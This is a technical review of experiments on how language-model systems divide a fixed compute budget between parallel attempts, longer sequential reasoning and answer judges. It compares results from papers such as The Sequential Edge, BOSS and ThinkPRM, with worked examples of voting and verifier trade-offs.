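Experiments with a fixed number of tokens give conflicting results on whether to spend them on separate attempts or on one longer attempt. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with 16,000 tokens, several parallel attempts were about 22% more accurate than one attempt prolonged by adding "Wait". *ParaThinker* (2025) compared, for instance, two paths of 16,000 tokens with one of 32,000 on AIME competition problems. A learned summary merged the paths, with no separate judge. On AIME 2024, this improved on a single path by up to 14.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 8.3% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The single path stopped improving at 32,000 tokens.

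*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that many short attempts run in parallel, without the model's usual reasoning, could be more accurate than one full-length attempt and much faster. The system chose among the answers by majority vote or by the model's confidence.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested five open models of at least 20 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Each model made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens, either independently or with each attempt building on the earlier ones, and a vote decided the answer. Building on earlier attempts scored higher in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% of the problems with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent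 ones.

The cap of 4,096 tokens may explain much of this. An independent attempt that reaches the cap contributes no answer, while a successive attempt can continue where the last one stopped. Successive attempts led by an average of about 19 percentage points on the AIME problems, which tend to need long solutions, but by only 4.5 points on GPQA-Diamond. The comparison also counts only the tokens the models write. By the sixth attempt, a model that rereads all its earlier work could have read up to 61,000 extra tokens.

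Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. In four settings, the headline accuracy for successive attempts is higher than the accuracy Sharma and Chopra list for any of the seven voting rules in the same setting. The gap is 10 points in two of these settings. Using the lower figures would only turn two of the wins into ties, so the overall pattern would hold.

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* that earlier work had not shown that successive attempts could reach answers that parallel sampling could not. They gave three open models 60 attempts at each problem in mathematics and games. On average, 53.8% of the sequences became trapped within four rounds, repeating a small set of similar answers. Switching between two models lowered the trapping rate by 21.2 percentage points, and the share of problems for which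 it found a correct answer was 3.3 points higher than with parallel sampling.

Sharma and Chopra's models made at most nine short attempts and had to settle on one answer, whereas Rance and colleagues counted any problem solved at some point in a long run. Building on earlier attempts may help a model at first, particularly when each attempt is short, but stop helping once the model repeats itself.

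Some tasks need one long chain of reasoning rather than many short ones. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) construct problems about whether points in a network are connected, on which one long chain can match exponentially many short ones. A chain too short to follow the path between two points can do little more than guess, and voting among many such chains doesn't solve this. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Gemma3 12B had to carry out a long series of steps without error. A majority vote among short answers improved its performance slightly, but spending the same number of tokens on reasoning improved it far more.

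### Why shared mistakes matter

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) offers a simple model that could explain the disagreement. A single attempt with budget b fails with probability ε(b), which falls towards a floor as b grows. Majority voting over separate attempts has its own floor, because the vote cannot correct a mistake that most attempts share.

In the paper's example, an attempt with reasoning budget b fails with probability ε(b) = 0.08 + 0.22e^(−b), which is about 16% for one unit of budget and 8% for unlimited reasoning. Suppose that all the attempts succeed or fail together with probability ρ and are otherwise independent. A vote among very many one-unit attempts then fails only when they all fail together, which has probability 0.16ρ. This is lower than the 8% for unlimited reasoning when ρ is less than about 0.5. The plotted results agree, with voting better at correlations of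 0 and 0.2 and longer reasoning better at 0.5 and 0.8.

Longer attempts should work better than voting over short ones when the short attempts all reach the length limit before finishing, because their failures are then highly correlated. Voting should work better on problems where the generator makes scattered mistakes. The model assumes that longer reasoning never hurts, which is not true of every task.

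### How the selector changes the best split

The best split also depends on how the system chooses its final answer. Suppose a short attempt is right 20% of the time, an attempt four times as long is right 40% of the time, and all attempts are independent. The table shows how often the system returns a correct answer under different selectors. The numbers are invented, and the system breaks ties at random.

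| Selector | 16 short attempts | 4 long attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable checker | 97% | 87% |
| Majority vote, every wrong answer different | 87% | 61% |
| Majority vote, every wrong answer the same | under 1% | 35% |
| Judge that scores 5% of wrong answers above every correct one | 51% | 78% |

A reliable checker needs only one correct attempt, so it works best with many short ones. The fallible judge in the last row overrates 5% of wrong answers but otherwise recognises correct answers perfectly. With 16 short attempts, at least one overrated wrong answer appears almost half the time. Long attempts work better with this judge because there are fewer of them and fewer are wrong.

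The equal-compute experiments either selected answers by voting, a learned summary or the model's confidence, or counted whether any attempt was right. They therefore give little guidance on how best to split the budget when using a reward model or a language model judge. An operator who copies a split that worked well with voting may generate too many candidates.

### Spending on the judge instead of the generator

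A developer can also generate fewer candidates and judge each one more carefully. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with a majority vote, which needs no judge. Their judge was a language model that reasoned about a solution before accepting or rejecting it, and the system averaged V such verdicts per solution. If a verdict is λ times as long as a solution, S solutions cost

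S · (1 + λV)

where one unit is the cost of generating a solution. With λ = 2 and 32 verdicts, each solution costs 65 units.

For Llama-3.1-8B on competition mathematics, a judge writing 32 verdicts per solution matched the majority vote with a quarter as many solutions. But when Singhi and colleagues included the compute used for judging, the judge needed 8 times as much compute as the vote to match it, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%. With the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, the judge needed 4 times as much compute to match the vote and 16 times as much to gain 2.5%.

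The judge helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30%, probably because a vote cannot pick a correct answer that few attempts reach. But the test sets were small, and the 3.8% gain corresponds to about five of 128 problems.

Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between solutions and verdicts. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per solution as C^0.39, where C is the total compute. With ten times the compute, the best split would have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. These exponents come from one model on one collection, and *NOVA* argues that no universal split exists, because the best one depends on how accuracy improves with judging and on the resources judging requires in each field.

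A judge that outputs only a score needs much less compute than one that writes out its reasoning. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that the scoring judge needs a single pass through the network, while the reasoning judge must generate M long texts to give M verdicts on each candidate.

*BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets one hard limit on tokens for each problem, covering everything the generator and judge read or write. Before each call, the system checks that the new prompt and the longest possible reply fit within the remaining tokens. It returns an answer once enough attempts agree. If they disagree but recent attempts have rarely produced a new answer, it stops generating. The judge then compares the rival answers in pairs, up to three times per pair and in random order, and gives each verdict as a single letter.

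With Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 tokens per problem, this gave an average accuracy of 60.5% on four collections of mathematics, science and general questions. A fixed division between generating and judging, tuned in advance, gave 59.3%. With the same candidates, a majority vote scored 58.4% and the judge 60.5%, so nearly all the benefit over voting came from better selection. The judge corrected 25.1% of the vote's errors when the candidates included a correct answer, and replaced 2.2% of the vote's correct answers with wrong ones.

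The benefit depended on the budget. The table compares the system with rivals that used about the same number of tokens on average.

| Average tokens | BOSS | Rival | Rival's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 58.4% | 58.6% | Sample until the votes are stable |
| 3,100 | 59.4% | 59.1% | Adjust the length of reasoning |
| 3,850 | 60.3% | 58.9% | Compare pairs on a fixed schedule |

Judging became worthwhile at far smaller budgets here than in Singhi and colleagues' experiments, probably because each verdict takes fewer tokens. Chang and colleagues' judge outputs one letter to compare two answers, whereas Singhi and colleagues' judge writes up to 2,048 tokens about every solution.

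A system can also use a small judge to decide where a larger one is worth using. In Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues' *CoBa* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge scores up to eight candidates and a 14-billion-parameter judge examines at most four of them. With three generators on mathematics and symbolic reasoning, *CoBa*'s accuracy averaged 85.1%, the same as a majority vote among 16 candidates. It used 58.9% fewer tokens than the majority vote, weighting each token by the size of the model that processed it.

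The saving is smaller when the system is compared with less wasteful methods. The version with two judges used only 18% fewer weighted tokens than a vote among eight candidates, which reached 84.5%. A smaller version of the system reached 82.9%, while a rule that stopped sampling early reached 83.5% with 15% fewer weighted tokens. As in Chang and colleagues' experiment, judging was a poor use of a modest budget.

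Zhou and colleagues also report a waiting time of 3,270 seconds for the 16-candidate vote and 201 seconds for a single candidate. The first is about 16 times the second, which suggests that they added up the candidates' times. With enough hardware to run all 16 at once, the vote might well finish before a system that decides in stages.

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) recommends another comparison, with a generator that gets a longer reasoning budget from the start and no extra judging. Zhou and colleagues do not really test this, because their long-reasoning baseline uses the same stored answer as their single-candidate baseline.

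### Longer verdicts or more of them

The judge's budget can also be spent on either longer judgments or more of them. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, trained ThinkPRM, a process reward model that writes out its reasoning about every step of a solution. The training set was only 1,000 examples of such checking, which another model wrote and the researchers filtered against human labels.

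The researchers increased ThinkPRM's compute in two ways. In the parallel method, ThinkPRM wrote K independent checks and they averaged the scores. In the sequential method, it wrote one check, then they prompted it to check again with phrases such as "Let's verify again" until it had done K rounds. They compared the two methods at equal token budgets with K = 2 and K = 4, using the scores to choose among solutions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generator.

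Neither approach was clearly better. Parallel checks did slightly better with eight solutions, but the test had only 100 problems, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. Parallel checks are also faster, which may be the better reason to prefer them. Increasing the number of checks from four to eight made little difference.

On 200 harder problems, ThinkPRM, a judge trained to check solutions, became more accurate as it reasoned for longer, whereas an untrained judge got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. Untrained judges often repeated themselves or tried to solve the problem from scratch, and many never reached a valid verdict. Capping a judge's reasoning therefore seems most useful when the judge is untrained.

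More checks reduce random error but not a bias the checks share. If a judge gives a wrong answer an average score of 0.7 and a correct one 0.6, one noisy score for each may favour the correct answer by luck, but averaging many scores makes the judge choose the wrong answer more consistently.

Khalifa and colleagues' comparison shows how to use a given judging budget, but not how large that budget should be. To find that out, an experiment would have to take the judging budget from the generator's share, as Singhi and colleagues' and Chang and colleagues' experiments did.

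### Combinations without measurements

Most of these experiments varied one or two quantities and fixed the rest. Singhi and colleagues varied the number of solutions and verdicts but limited each solution to 1,024 tokens in their main tests. Chang and colleagues used the same limit. Sharma and Chopra varied the number of attempts but not the cap on each one. *Parallel-Probe* and *ParaThinker* varied the number and length of attempts together, without a separate judge.

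None of them included tool calls, and the BATS results on web research do not separate the effect of more searches from that of more attempts. No experiment here tests whether a developer should spend the next dollar on another search, another candidate or better judging.

Caps that work best when tuned separately may not work best together. The best N for 1,000-token candidates could be too high for 8,000-token ones, which are more often right, so having a judge choose among them helps less. The experiments also measured accuracy but not how far judge scores diverged from true quality as the budget split changed. In training, Tan and colleagues varied group size and total compute, but not reasoning length or judging.

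An operator can measure the main interactions by testing two settings each for candidates, reasoning length, tool calls and judging, which gives 16 combinations. With 400 labelled prompts and an accuracy near 60%, each combination has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Running every combination on the same prompts makes smaller differences detectable. The operator should also record all the resources each combination uses, including everything the judge reads.
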